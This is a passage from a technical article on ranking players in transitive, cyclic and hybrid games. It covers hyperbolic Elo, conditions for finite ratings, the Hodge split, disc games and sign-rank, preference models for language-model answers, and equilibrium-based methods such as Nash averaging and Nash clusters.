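| 2 against 3 | 0.06 | −0.30 | 0.003 |
| 2 against 4 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.088 |
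| 3 against 4 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.084 |

Elo puts player 3 above player 2, even though player 2 wins 53% of the matches between them. Player 2 loses heavily to player 1, while player 3 wins heavily against player 4, so player 3 has the better average.

Hyperbolic Elo has three steps:

1. Replace each payoff P_ij with tanh(βP_ij)/β, where β is a positive number.
2. Fit Elo ratings to the new payoffs.
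3. Convert the predicted payoffs back by reversing the first step.

The tanh curve is nearly straight around zero and flattens further out, so it shrinks large payoffs much more than small ones. With β = 7, payoffs of 0.88 and 0.20 become 0.143 and 0.126, while 0.06 becomes 0.057. Heavy wins then have little more influence than ordinary ones, and the ratings are in the right order: 0.21, −0.01, −0.02 and −0.17.

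The result on average win rates explains why a large enough β always works. Suppose i beats j in a regular transitive game with n players. Let P_min and P_max be the smallest and largest positive payoffs. The match between i and j puts i's total ahead of j's by at least 2P_min. Against each of the other n − 2 players, i can do worse than j by at most P_max − P_min, because transitivity rules out the case in which j beats k and k beats i. So i has the higher total whenever

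P_max / P_min < n/(n − 2).

For three players the limit is 3, which corresponds exactly to the threshold d = 3g − 1. For 20 players it is only about 1.11. As β increases, the transformed payoffs become almost equal in size and their ratio approaches 1. The Elo order then matches the order by number of opponents beaten, which is always correct in a regular transitive game. (Vadori and Savani's proof also requires the transformed payoffs to be small, because it approximates the Elo curve with a straight line.)

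Hyperbolic Elo can distort the sizes of the payoffs. In the table, it predicts that player 1 will certainly beat player 4, when the actual win rate is 73%, and it gives player 3 a 54% win rate against player 4 instead of 81%. It also needs more data than ordinary Elo when updating after each match, because it tracks the average result for every pair. In a simulation of a transitive game with ten players, Vadori and Savani found that ordinary Elo misplaced four players, while hyperbolic Elo with β = 5 ranked all ten correctly.

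### Ratings that keep only the order

Vadori and Savani use hyperbolic Elo to prove that a regular game is transitive exactly when each player can have a rating Φ_i such that

P_ij > 0 exactly when Φ_i > Φ_j.

They call this kind of rating an ordinal potential, a term from game theory. A potential is a single function that shows whether someone gains by changing strategy. If two people have both picked player j, one of them gains by switching to i exactly when Φ_i is larger than Φ_j.

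The theorem also follows from the earlier result that a regular game is transitive exactly when it has a perfect ranking. An ordinal potential gives a perfect ranking, and if a perfect ranking exists, the number of opponents each player beats is an ordinal potential.

An ordinal potential, like a ranking, can't predict how often a player wins or show which of two players does better against a third. In the three-player game with g = 0.55 and d = 0.95, player 1 has the highest potential but has only a 55% chance of beating player 3, compared with 95% for player 2. Bertrand and colleagues add a second number for each player to capture some of these differences.

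### Elo when its model is wrong

When no ratings reproduce the true win rates, more data doesn't solve the problem. According to *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026), the fit approaches the additive game with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true one, a standard measure of the mismatch between two sets of probabilities. This measure gives more weight to pairs that meet more often, so the Elo ranking can depend on who plays whom.

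Tang and colleagues show that ratings can put players in the wrong order even in a strongly transitive game. In their five-player example, player 2 would beat player 3 60% of the time, but the two never meet. The only matches are between players 1 and 2, 2 and 4, 4 and 5, and 3 and 5. Player 3 wins 99% of matches against player 5, the weakest player, and gets a rating of 4.60 in log-odds. Player 2 loses to player 1 and wins only 70% of matches against player 4, and gets a rating of 0.89. With 10,000 simulated matches, the confidence intervals for the two ratings were 4.18 to 4.68 and 0.72 to 1.17. These intervals measure only random error, so they don't show that the order is wrong.

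A ranking can also look wrong because it orders players by how often they win when the reader expects an order by average score. *AnyRank* (2026) compares three policies, which are programs for controlling a robot. One scores 1 in 70% of trials and 0 in the rest, while another averages 0.85. A Bradley–Terry fit puts the 70% policy first, however much data it has. But if the other policy scores close to 0.85 every time, the 70% policy wins 70% of their direct comparisons. The fit then orders these two policies correctly by how often they win, though not by average score.

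*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) notes that researchers rarely check whether linear stochastic transitivity holds. Tang and colleagues tested the narrower Elo model on eight datasets, including chess, Go, tennis and votes about AI models, and rejected it on all eight. They fitted ratings to half of the matches, then checked whether these ratings improved predictions for the other half beyond what new ratings could achieve, which they wouldn't if the model were right. This test didn't reject the model on the votes about AI models, so they designed another, which did. Rejection doesn't show that the model's error is large. The Go dataset, for example, has nearly 13 million games, enough to detect even a small error.

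Elo still predicted well. Elo or a similar system (Glicko or TrueSkill) predicted best on seven of the eight datasets. In tennis, Elo had an average prediction error (log loss) of 0.624, compared with 0.682 for a method that estimated every pair's win rate separately and 0.693 for guessing 50% every time. The exception was the card game Hearthstone, which had only 27 decks and an average of more than 4,600 games per deck. Tang and colleagues attribute this pattern to the amount of data. A flexible model can describe more kinds of game, but with few matches per player, its estimates are so noisy that a simpler, slightly wrong model predicts better.

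### When the ratings become infinite

Elo can also fail to give finite ratings. If A and B meet once and A wins, raising A's rating lead over B always makes that result more likely, so no finite lead fits best.

The fitting equations show when this happens in a round robin in which each pair plays once, without draws. Adding up the equations for any group of players sets the group's total predicted wins equal to its total actual wins. Each match within the group adds one win to both totals, so these matches cancel, and the group's predicted wins against outsiders must equal its actual wins against them. Finite ratings give every match a probability strictly between 0 and 1, so the predicted number can't be zero. But if the results form more than one tier, the players in the bottom tier have no wins against outsiders, so finite ratings are impossible.

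If all the players form one tier, the best-fitting ratings are finite. Extremely widely spread ratings would have a large gap somewhere, and because everyone is in one tier, somebody below the gap beat somebody above it. That result would have a tiny probability under the model, so such ratings fit badly.

Zermelo and, later, L. R. Ford showed that ratings are finite exactly when, however the players are divided into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. In a single round robin, cyclic results therefore give finite ratings, while transitive and hybrid results drive some of the gaps between ratings to infinity.

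Suppose the three versions of the six-player game are the results of single matches. Version 3 is cyclic, and its ratings on the chess scale are about 463 for A, 308 for B, C and D, and 0 for E and F. Version 2 has a perfect ranking, but the rating gap between any two neighbours is infinite. In version 1, B, C and D have equal ratings, but the gaps between the tiers are infinite. Finite ratings are therefore no evidence that a ranking fits the results.

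The problem comes more from the observed results than from the underlying game. If every player has some chance of winning every match, the true win rates always give finite ratings, and with enough matches, both players in every pair will win at least once. Playing more matches doesn't help with deterministic strategies, because they get the same result every time.

There are several ways to keep the ratings finite:

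- **Penalise large ratings.** Tang and colleagues add (λ/2) Σ r_i² to the quantity that the fit minimises, with λ = 10.
- **Use a prior.** Bayesian systems such as Bayeselo start with assumptions about which ratings are plausible and combine them with the results.
- **Add imaginary matches.** When estimating separate win rates for each pair, Tang and colleagues add five wins for each side. Adding wins in both directions would also keep Elo ratings finite.
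- **Update in small steps.** A chess rating typically changes by at most 10 to 40 points per game, so it remains finite after any finite number of games.

In a complete round robin, the penalty doesn't change the order of the players. It adds λr_i to the predicted side of each player's equation, and that side increases with r_i, so more wins still mean a higher rating. But the penalty determines the size of any gap that would otherwise be infinite. If two players meet once, the winner leads by about 17 points on the chess scale with λ = 10, and by about 117 with λ = 1.

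## Can a game be split into a ranked part and a cyclic part?

Elo-style ratings reproduce every win rate only when the game is additive. Every payoff matrix can be written in exactly one way as the sum of an additive game (the ranked part) and a zero-average game (the "cyclic part"). But the two parts don't correspond to transitive and cyclic games. A game without cycles usually has a nonzero "cyclic part", and a cyclic game can have a larger ranked part than a transitive one.

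### The Hodge split

Strang and colleagues credit Jiang and colleagues, who published in 2011, with introducing the Hodge split (in full, the discrete Helmholtz–Hodge decomposition) as a general method of ranking. For a complete payoff matrix it has three steps:

1. Give each player a rating r_i equal to their average payoff, (Σ_j P_ij)/n, counting the zero against themselves.
2. The ranked part of each payoff is r_i − r_j.
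3. The cyclic part is whatever remains, C_ij = P_ij − (r_i − r_j).

The ratings sum to zero because P_ij and P_ji cancel. Player i's cyclic payoffs therefore sum to n·r_i − n·r_i + Σ_j r_j = 0, so the cyclic part is a zero-average game.

The split is unique. Suppose P_ij = (g_i − g_j) + Z_ij for some ratings g and some zero-average game Z. Averaging both sides over all opponents j removes Z and leaves r_i = g_i − ḡ, where ḡ is the average of the g's. The two sets of ratings differ only by a constant, so r_i − r_j = g_i − g_j, and Z must equal C.

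The squares of the two parts also add up to the squares of the payoffs. This follows if the products (r_i − r_j)C_ij sum to zero over all i and j, and they do, because each rating multiplies a row or column of C, which sums to zero. We can therefore say what percentage of the squared payoff each part holds. It also makes the ranked part the closest additive game to P, by squared error. (The proof that Balduzzi and colleagues print multiplies the payoff of one pair by the payoff of an unrelated pair. That sum is zero for any two games, so the proof works only if the two payoffs come from the same pair.)

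Strang and colleagues split the log-odds instead of the payoffs, so a game that fits the Elo model exactly has no cyclic part. For example, if A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, then under the Elo model A beats C 98.8% of the time. Splitting the payoffs of this game would give a cyclic part that accounts for 5.8% of the sum of squared payoffs. However, log-odds are infinite when one player always beats another.

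### Why a game without cycles has a "cyclic part"

Suppose the favourite always wins in the six-player example, so that every payoff is 1 or −1. A player's rating is then their wins minus their losses, divided by six:

| | Ratings of A to F, in sixths | Ranked part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (hybrid) | 5, 1, 1, 1, −3, −5 | 68.9% | 31.1% |
| Version 2 (transitive) | 5, 3, 1, −1, −3, −5 | 77.8% | 22.2% |
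| Version 3 (cyclic) | 3, 1, 1, 1, −3, −3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |

Version 2 has a perfect ranking, but more than a fifth of its squared payoff is in the cyclic part, because rating differences grow with distance in the ranking while the payoffs stay the same size. A's rating is 2/6 above B's and 10/6 above F's, but A beats both by 1. The cyclic part is the payoff minus the rating difference, which is +0.67 for A against B and −0.67 for A against F. In the cyclic part, each player beats the next in the alphabet and F beats A, although F never beats anybody in the game itself.

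The same thing happens in every transitive game with payoffs of ±1 and more than two players. The kth player has n − k wins and k − 1 losses, and so a rating of (n + 1 − 2k)/n. The squares of these ratings sum to (n² − 1)/(3n). Over all pairs, the squared differences between ratings sum to n times that, or (n² − 1)/3. The payoffs themselves have squares that sum to the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2. Dividing gives the ranked part's share:

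2(n + 1)/(3n)

When the better player always wins, the ranked part makes up 100% of the game for two players and 70% for 20, and its share approaches two-thirds as players are added. A cyclic part of about a third is therefore not evidence of cycles in such a game.

With payoffs of ±1, the ratings depend only on win totals, so the split contains the same information as the number of circular triads, d. For n players, the ranked share is 2(n + 1)/(3n) − 16d/(n²(n − 1)). It is 66.2% for the 20-player game with one upset, slightly below the 70% of a transitive game, and 10% for the champion and the table of 19.

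The split adds information when win rates vary, but it doesn't show whether a game is transitive, cyclic or hybrid. Suppose that A to F have ratings 0.1 apart, with A the highest, and that payoffs equal the rating differences, as in an additive game, except that every player loses by 0.1 to the player directly below. F beats E, E beats D, and so on up to A, who beats F, so the game is cyclic. But its ranked part accounts for 82.2% of the squared payoff, more than in version 2, because the upsets between neighbours are small compared with A's win over F by 0.5.

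Low ranked shares should also be compared with a baseline. If coin tosses decide every result, the ranked part accounts for 2/n of the squared payoff on average. For six players this is 33.3%, the same share as in version 3. Strang and colleagues prove more generally that, when players' traits are independent draws from one population, the expected sizes of the two parts depend on the number of players, the number of pairs who can meet, and the correlation ρ between one player's results against two different opponents. In a full round robin with payoffs of ±1, the expected ranked share is 2(1 + (n − 2)ρ)/n. Coin tosses have ρ = 0. If the better player always wins, ρ is 1/3, which gives the same formula as before for transitive games.

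The shares also depend on who is on the list, because each rating is an average over that list. Rock-paper-scissors has no ranked part, but adding a second copy of scissors gives rock a rating of 1/4 and paper a rating of −1/4, which raises the ranked part's share to 10%.

### Disc games

The cyclic part of a large game can combine several patterns. To describe them, Balduzzi and colleagues use the disc game, in which each player is a point (u_i, v_i) in the plane and the payoff between i and j is

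u_i v_j − v_i u_j.

Bertrand and colleagues use the same expression for log-odds, as do Liu and colleagues in their sorting method. It equals the two points' distances from the origin, multiplied together and by the sine of the counterclockwise angle from i to j. So i beats j when j is less than half a turn counterclockwise from i. (The proof in Bertrand and colleagues has the angle the other way round, which swaps winners and losers but doesn't affect the conclusions.)

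The convex hull of a disc game's points is the region inside a rubber band stretched around all of them. Bertrand and colleagues show that the game is cyclic if the origin is strictly inside the hull, and transitive if it is outside.

If the origin is inside the hull, every gap between neighbouring directions is less than half a turn, so each player beats the next one counterclockwise, all the way round. If the origin is outside, all the players fit within less than half a turn, and each beats everyone further counterclockwise, which gives a perfect order. The argument requires that no two players tie, which happens when they lie in the same or exactly opposite directions. For example, adding a second copy of scissors to rock-paper-scissors creates a tie and makes the game hybrid, even though the origin is still inside the hull.

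A disc game without ties is therefore never hybrid. A player also cannot beat all three members of a circular triad, because the players they beat all lie within the same half turn and so form a perfect order. In versions 1 and 3, A beats B, C and D, which form a circular triad, so neither version can be a disc game, whatever the win rates.

### Does a long cycle need many dimensions?

By a result in linear algebra, every n × n payoff matrix is a sum of at most n/2 disc games whose vectors are all orthogonal, meaning that the entry-by-entry products of any two vectors sum to zero. This sum is called the normal decomposition. The number of disc games is half the rank of the matrix, and Balduzzi and colleagues use the rank to measure a game's dimension.

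They remark that the longest cycle sets a lower bound on this dimension, because a cycle of n players has rank n − 1 if n is odd and n − 2 if n is even. This is correct if each player beats the next by the same amount and ties with everyone who isn't a neighbour in the cycle, but it isn't true of cycles in general. In a disc game, 1,001 players evenly spaced around a circle form a cycle of 1,001, but the rank is two. The rank is higher in the first case only because players who aren't neighbours tie.

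A transitive game's payoff matrix can also have a high rank. Version 2 with payoffs of ±1 has rank six, so it takes three discs to reproduce. They account for 92.9%, 6.7% and 0.5% of the squared payoff. In the largest disc, the six players are 30 degrees apart, so they span 150 degrees and the disc is transitive. This disc fits version 2 much better than the Hodge split's ranked part, which accounts for 77.8%, because it uses two numbers for each player instead of one.

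### At most one disc is transitive

Bertrand and colleagues prove that a normal decomposition contains at most one transitive disc. If a disc is transitive, all its points lie on one side of some line through the origin. Rotating the plane leaves every payoff unchanged, so we can rotate the disc until every v_i is positive. If two discs were transitive, we could do this to both and get two vectors with only positive entries. Their dot product would be positive, but it must be zero because vectors from different discs are orthogonal.

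On this basis, they call a whole game transitive if its largest disc is transitive, so a game with cycles can count as transitive by their definition.

There are two ways to use discs for prediction. Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and other colleagues proposed in 2018, first removes a ranked part based on averages and then fits k discs to the rest, so each player has 2k + 1 numbers. Bertrand and colleagues fit the discs directly, with 2k numbers per player, and don't force any disc to be transitive.

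They tested their method on mixtures of an Elo game and a cyclic disc game by predicting win rates withheld from the fit. On the pure disc game, Elo had a mean squared error of 0.079, while a single fitted disc had an error of 0.0000026. On an equal mixture, one disc did barely better than Elo (0.034 against 0.036), but two discs reduced the error to 0.0025. A mixture needs at least two discs because one disc can't be both ranked and cyclic.

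### Strength and consistency

When every v_i is positive, a disc game's log-odds can be rewritten as

v_i v_j (u_i/v_i − u_j/v_j).

Bertrand and colleagues call u_i/v_i the player's strength and v_i the player's consistency. The stronger player is always favoured to win. A more consistent player beats weaker opponents more often and loses to stronger ones more often, so their results are more predictable. If every player's consistency is 1, the model is the same as Elo.

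The extra number solves the problem with the three-player game in which player 1 beats both others 55% of the time and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Elo puts player 2 first. These scores reproduce all three win rates:

| Player | Strength | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.94 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 1.47 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

Player 1 is the strongest, but its low consistency keeps all its matches close to even.

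The scores can also be updated after each match. An expected result raises both players' consistency and an upset lowers it. The scores aren't unique, though. Strengths of 5.89, 1.96 and 0 with consistencies of 0.03, 1.5 and 1 give the same win rates. A small rotation of the disc changes both sets of scores without changing any payoff, so only the order of the strengths has a fixed meaning.

With more than three players, one disc may not be enough, and then even that order can be wrong. Vadori and Savani applied the normal decomposition to the four-player transitive game they use to show that Elo fails. In the transitive disc, player 3 has a strength of 0.17 and player 2 has −1.05, although player 2 beats player 3. The ranked part of multidimensional Elo also ranks player 3 above player 2.

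### A transitive game made of two cyclic discs

Vadori and Savani also found a transitive game whose normal decomposition has no transitive disc at all. Its five players are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5:

| Pair | Payoff | First disc | Second disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 1 against 3 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| 1 against 4 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 1 against 5 | 0.01 | −0.34 | 0.35 |
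| 2 against 3 | 0.01 | −0.35 | 0.36 |
| 2 against 4 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| 2 against 5 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| 3 against 4 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| 3 against 5 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| 4 against 5 | 0.99 | 0.994 | −0.004 |

The first disc contains the cycle 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 and the second contains 1, 5, 3, 4, 2. Where one disc gives the wrong winner, the other is just large enough to correct it. The decomposition fits the sizes of the payoffs, and six of the ten are so close to zero that a small error reverses the winner.

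The Hodge split doesn't do well on this game either. Its ranked part accounts for only 42.5% of the squared payoff and puts player 4 above player 3, even though player 3 wins 71.5% of the matches between them. Vadori and Savani describe games that split into only cyclic discs as rare, but this one example shows that the kinds of discs in a game don't determine the game's kind.

### Matching the winners first

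To fix this, they fit the sign of each payoff before its size. The sign-rank of a game is the smallest rank of any antisymmetric matrix (one with entries M_ij = −M_ji) that has the same winners, losers and ties as the game. Every regular transitive game has sign-rank two, because the differences between suitable ratings have the right signs. One disc is therefore enough to match the signs in Version 2, although matching its payoffs takes three.

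Versions 1 and 3 have sign-rank four, so each needs two discs. In version 1, a ranked disc puts B, C and D level, and a cyclic disc separates them. In version 3, the first disc arranges A, the trio (B, C and D), E and F in a circle, and the second again separates the trio.

For this, Vadori and Savani use the neural network that recovered the AlphaStar tiers. It finds one ranked part and a chosen number of cyclic discs. It also learns increasing curves that convert the sum of these parts into payoffs, as the Elo curve does for rating differences. Training gives a weight of 1,000 to a contradiction between the ranked part and a result, 10 to a wrong sign in the cyclic part, and 1 to an error in size.

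When the method succeeds, a transitive game has no cyclic part and a cyclic game has no ranked part. This fits the definitions much better than the Hodge split does, but it has the same problem as ranking by tiers. In the 20-player game with one upset, for example, the ranked part must be zero.

They compared the methods on samples of up to 100 players from nine games, hiding 10% of the payoffs during fitting. Apart from Elo, each method had three discs. These are the percentages of pairs for which each method picked the right winner, leaving out ties and starting with the game on which Elo did worst:

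| Game | Elo | Multidimensional Elo | Normal decomposition | Vadori and Savani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,3-Blotto | 71 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Blotto | 77 | 94 | 95 | 95 |
| Kuhn poker | 81 | 91 | 92 | 96 |
| Go (size 4) | 84 | 93 | 93 | 97 |
| AlphaStar | 86 | 92 | 92 | 95 |
| Connect Four | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Quoridor (size 4) | 87 | 92 | 93 | 96 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 93 | 96 | 96 | 98 |
| Hex (size 3) | 93 | 96 | 97 | 98 |

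Their method was at least as accurate as the others on every game and up to four percentage points better than the normal decomposition, though slower to compute. The percentages include the payoffs used for fitting as well as the hidden ones, so they aren't a pure test of prediction. They are also weak evidence about the ranked part, because Vadori and Savani left it out whenever a sample was cyclic, as 67 of the 81 were. Elo ratings still picked the right winner in 71% to 93% of pairs, so a single number per player can predict most results even in a game that has no ranked part by their definition.

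### An open conjecture, and a counterexample to half of it

Vadori and Savani prove that a regular game is cyclic exactly when its signs match those of a sum of cyclic discs that all share a maximal cycle. The sum may need more discs than the sign-rank requires. They conjecture that a regular game is cyclic exactly when cyclic discs alone can achieve its sign-rank.

As worded, half of the conjecture is false. Here are two cyclic discs whose sum is hybrid:

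| Pair | First disc | Second disc | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| a against c | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| a against d | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| b against c | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| c against d | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| d against b | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The points for a, b, c and d are (4, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−5, −1) in the first disc, and (1, 1), (−3, −1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the second. The first disc has the cycle a, c, d, b and the second has a, d, b, c. In the sum, a beats everyone and b, c and d form a circular triad. No single disc can produce these signs, so the sign-rank is four. Two cyclic discs therefore achieve the sign-rank of a game that isn't cyclic. The discs' vectors aren't orthogonal, but the conjecture doesn't require that. The example doesn't settle the other half of the conjecture, that cyclic discs can achieve the sign-rank of every cyclic game.

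### Preferences between a language model's answers

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the split to preferences between a language model's answers. The players are possible answers to a prompt, and one answer beats another if people tend to prefer it. The reward models that developers commonly train can't represent a cycle, because they give each answer a single number and predict preferences from those numbers with the Elo formula.

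Huang and colleagues add a cyclic part. Their model gives each answer a reward and a unit vector. The log-odds that one answer is preferred to another are the difference in their rewards plus a sum of one or more disc games, weighted according to the prompt.

They include a separate reward because a single disc can't represent an answer that beats all three members of a cycle. To test this, they constructed preferences in which three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. A model with one disc and no reward failed to learn the cycle. A model with two discs learned more slowly than the model that combines a disc with a reward, and ended up less accurate. The experiment tests what the models can represent and doesn't measure how often real preferences form cycles.

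On RewardBench 2, a test that mostly asks a model to pick the best of four answers, the combined model had the highest average score with both of the language models they built on:

| Language model | Reward only | Best with discs only | Reward and one disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

The combined model beat the best alternative by 1.23 and 0.85 points. Removing one component at a time, such as the limit on rewards, had effects of up to a similar size, changing the average by between −1.14 and +0.58 points. Huang and colleagues emphasise the part of the test with several equally good answers, where the combined model based on Llama scored 74.51 against 73.53 for rewards alone. Scores there go up in steps of 1/102, so the difference is one question.

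They also used the preference models to train other language models, starting with extra weight on the ranked part and gradually bringing in the cyclic part. With Gemma-2-9B-it, this raised the win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark from 38.38% to 52.20%, compared with 48.79% for a reward-only model and standard training. That comparison changed both the preference model and the training schedule. In a separate test that changed only the schedule, the gradual one added 1.75 points on AlpacaEval, but in one round of training it scored lower than fixed weights on another benchmark, MT-Bench (8.14 against 8.42).

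The learned parts aren't a true Hodge split. For the discs to form a zero-average game, the answers' vectors must average zero. In a model based on Gemma-2B-it, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), which is far from zero for vectors of length 1. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the discs may contain some of the ranking. For any given set of answers to a prompt, one can easily correct this afterwards by subtracting the average vector from each answer's vector and adding each answer's average disc score to its reward. The predictions stay the same, but the reward then contains the whole ranked part.

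## What can be reported when no ranking fits?

Every ranking of the players in a cyclic game contradicts some result, unless it puts them all in the same place. Kemeny's and Slater's rules settle for a ranking with few or small contradictions, and disc scores give each player two or more numbers. Another option is to report how many opponents each player beats, a group of winners, or a set of weights. This table applies five such methods to versions 1 and 3 of the six-player game, with payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss:

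| Method | Version 1 (hybrid) | Version 3 (cyclic) |
|---|---|---|
| Win totals | A 5; B, C, D 3 each; E 1; F 0 | A 4; B, C, D 3 each; E, F 1 each |
| Top tier | A | everyone |
| Equilibrium weights | A 1; others 0 | A, F 1/3 each; B, C, D 1/9 each; E 0 |
| Nash clusters | A, then BCD, then E, then F | ABCDF, then E |
| α-Rank (large α) | A 100%; others 0% | A 44%; B, C, D 14% each; F 11%; E 3% |

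All five methods rank A first in version 1. In version 3, one method ties F with A and another ties F for last.

### Win totals

A player's Copeland score is the number of opponents it beats. Rubinstein proved in 1980 that, in a round robin without ties, ranking by this score is the only method that satisfies three axioms. *Rankings for Bipartite Tournaments via Chain Editing* (2021) names them as anonymity, positive responsiveness and independence of irrelevant matches:

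- The ranking doesn't depend on what the players are called.
- If i ranks level with j or higher, and then one of i's losses becomes a win, i ranks above j.
- The order of i and j doesn't depend on matches in which neither of them plays.

In version 1, renaming B as C, C as D and D as B leaves all the results the same, so these three players tie under the anonymity axiom. Version 2 reverses D's win over B. Under the axioms, B then moves above C because it has gained a win, and D drops below C because it has lost one. The order is now B, C, D, which is also their order by wins.

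The independence axiom is the most debatable, because it rules out extra credit for beating a strong opponent. In version 3, E's only win is over F, and F's only win is over A, the player with the most wins. Suppose B, C and D beat A instead of losing to it. Neither E nor F plays in those matches, so by independence their relative order can't change. Now E beats F, F beats A, A beats E, and all three lose to everyone else. By anonymity the three are level, so E and F must be level in version 3 too.

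*Tournament design* (2024), a review of research on sports tournaments, notes that Henriet extended the theorem in 1985 to allow ties, each worth half a win. Football doesn't fit this pattern because it gives three points for a win and one for a draw. A team with a win and a loss gets three points and a team with two draws gets two, and the first team would still have more points if every result were reversed.

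Independence is also harder to satisfy outside round robins. *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* (2016) proves that no scoring method for general paired comparisons can satisfy both independence and a certain kind of monotonicity.

### The top tier

Another option is to report a group of winners without ranking them. This group, the top tier, is the smallest one whose members all beat everyone outside it. Voting theorists call it the top cycle or the Smith set.

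The top tier is often too large to be useful. According to *Reinforcement learning from comparisons* (2013), it contains everybody in a totally random tournament. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein note in *Tournament Solutions* that it can even contain an option that every voter considers worse than some other option. For example, suppose three voters rank four options in the orders ZWXY, XYZW and YZWX. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, Z beats W and W beats X, so all four are in the top tier, although every voter prefers Z to W.

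### The equilibrium mixture

Suppose again that two people each pick a player to compete for them. A mixture gives the probability of picking each player. An equilibrium mixture has an average payoff of at least zero against every player, so no opponent can expect to beat it. At least one such mixture always exists, even if every player loses to somebody.

In version 1, always picking A is the only equilibrium, because any mixture that includes another player has a negative payoff against A.

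In version 3, a to f denote the weights of A to F. E gets no weight. In equilibrium, every player with weight scores exactly zero against the mixture, and no player scores more. B does at least as well as E against every opponent, and better against E itself. So if E had any weight, E would score zero and B would score more than zero, which is impossible.

Suppose the other five all have some weight. The mixture must then score zero against each of them:

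- against A: f − b − c − d = 0
- against B: a + d − c − f = 0
- against C: a + b − d − f = 0
- against D: a + c − b − f = 0
- against F: b + c + d − a = 0

Adding the equations for B, C and D gives a = f, and then the same equations give b = c = d. The equation for A gives f = 3b. The weights must add up to 1, so A and F get 1/3 each and B, C and D get 1/9 each. Against E, the mixture scores 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so E can't beat the mixture either.

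"Reinforcement learning from comparisons" credits Fisher and Ryan, and separately Laffond and colleagues, with proving that the equilibrium is unique when every payoff is 1 or −1. Every player with weight in the equilibrium belongs to the top tier. In a totally random tournament, about half of the players have weight.

Voting theorists call the equilibrium a maximal lottery, because one can elect a candidate by drawing lots with these probabilities. They usually use the margins of victory as payoffs. In a cycle of three, each candidate's probability is then proportional to the margin between the other two. In Condorcet's second example, X beats Y by 6 votes, Y beats Z by 24 and Z beats X by 10. X therefore gets 24/40, or 60%, while Y gets 25% and Z gets 15%. By contrast, Condorcet's rule and Kemeny's both elect Y.

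*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) quotes Rivest and Shen, who consider the lottery "simple to use in practice" and probably easier to implement than instant-runoff voting.

### Should F get as much as A?

In version 3, F beats one opponent and A beats four, but they have the same weight. E also beats one opponent but has zero weight. These weights are right if the question is which player to pick against an opponent who is also picking. Someone who always picks A loses to an opponent who picks F, the only player who beats A. Picking E is never better than picking B, whichever player the opponent picks.

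The equilibrium mixture is a poor guide to who is strongest. Against an opponent drawn at random from the six players, A wins 75% of the time, the mixture wins only 53%, and F alone wins 25%, counting a match between a player and itself as half a win.

A player's weight can even fall when the player improves. Suppose the favourite in every pair of version 3 wins 70% of the time, which leaves the weights unchanged. If A then improves to 90% against B, C, D and E, its weight falls from 1/3 to 1/4, while F's rises to 1/2. F gains because it beats A, which is now a more dangerous opponent. Brandt and colleagues similarly warn that the weights need not represent strength. Voting theorists call the players with positive weight the bipartisan set.

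A small change in one win rate can also change the weights sharply. If every favourite again wins 70% of the time, except that F beats A only 51% of the time, then A and F get 49% each, and B, C and D share the remaining 2%. If F instead beats A 49% of the time, A gets all the weight. These two cases would be hard to tell apart with a limited number of matches.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues proposed using the equilibrium to evaluate AI agents in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), and called the method Nash averaging. It uses log-odds as payoffs. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one with maximum entropy, which spreads the weight most evenly. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) shows why there is only one such equilibrium. Any blend of two equilibria is also an equilibrium, so if two different equilibria tied for the highest entropy, a blend of them would have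 higher entropy than either.

A player's Nash average is its average payoff against the equilibrium. With payoffs of ±1, the Nash averages in version 1 are 0 for A and −1 for everyone else. In version 3, they are −1/3 for E and 0 for the other five.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium can jump when the data change slightly. They prove a weaker result: a mixture that is unbeatable on slightly wrong data can be beaten only slightly on the true data.

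They also applied the method to 20 agents on 54 Atari video games, as a contest between one player picking agents and another picking games. A human baseline tied for first place, and they suggest that AI had not yet exceeded human performance on these games. But every competitor with positive weight in the equilibrium ties for first place by construction, as F does with A, so the tie shows only that the human had positive weight. A few games that the agents of the time played badly could explain that.

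### Nash clusters

The equilibrium does not order the players it gives zero weight, such as B, C, D, E and F in version 1. Czarnecki and colleagues deal with this by repeating the calculation. The players with positive weight form the first Nash cluster. Removing them and finding the equilibrium of the remaining players gives the second cluster, and so on until no players are left.

In version 1 this gives the clusters A, BCD, E and F, which match the tiers. In version 3 it separates E from the others, although there is only one tier. In a regular game, each cluster lies within a single tier, so the clusters either match the tiers or subdivide them.

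The drawback is that a player in a lower cluster can beat one in a higher cluster, as E beats F. The order holds only for the clusters as teams. Each cluster's equilibrium mixture has an average payoff of at least zero against every player in the lower clusters, because those players were still available when the mixture was calculated.

The number of players in a cluster can also measure how cyclic a game is at that level. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) applies this measure to records of human games.

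### α-Rank

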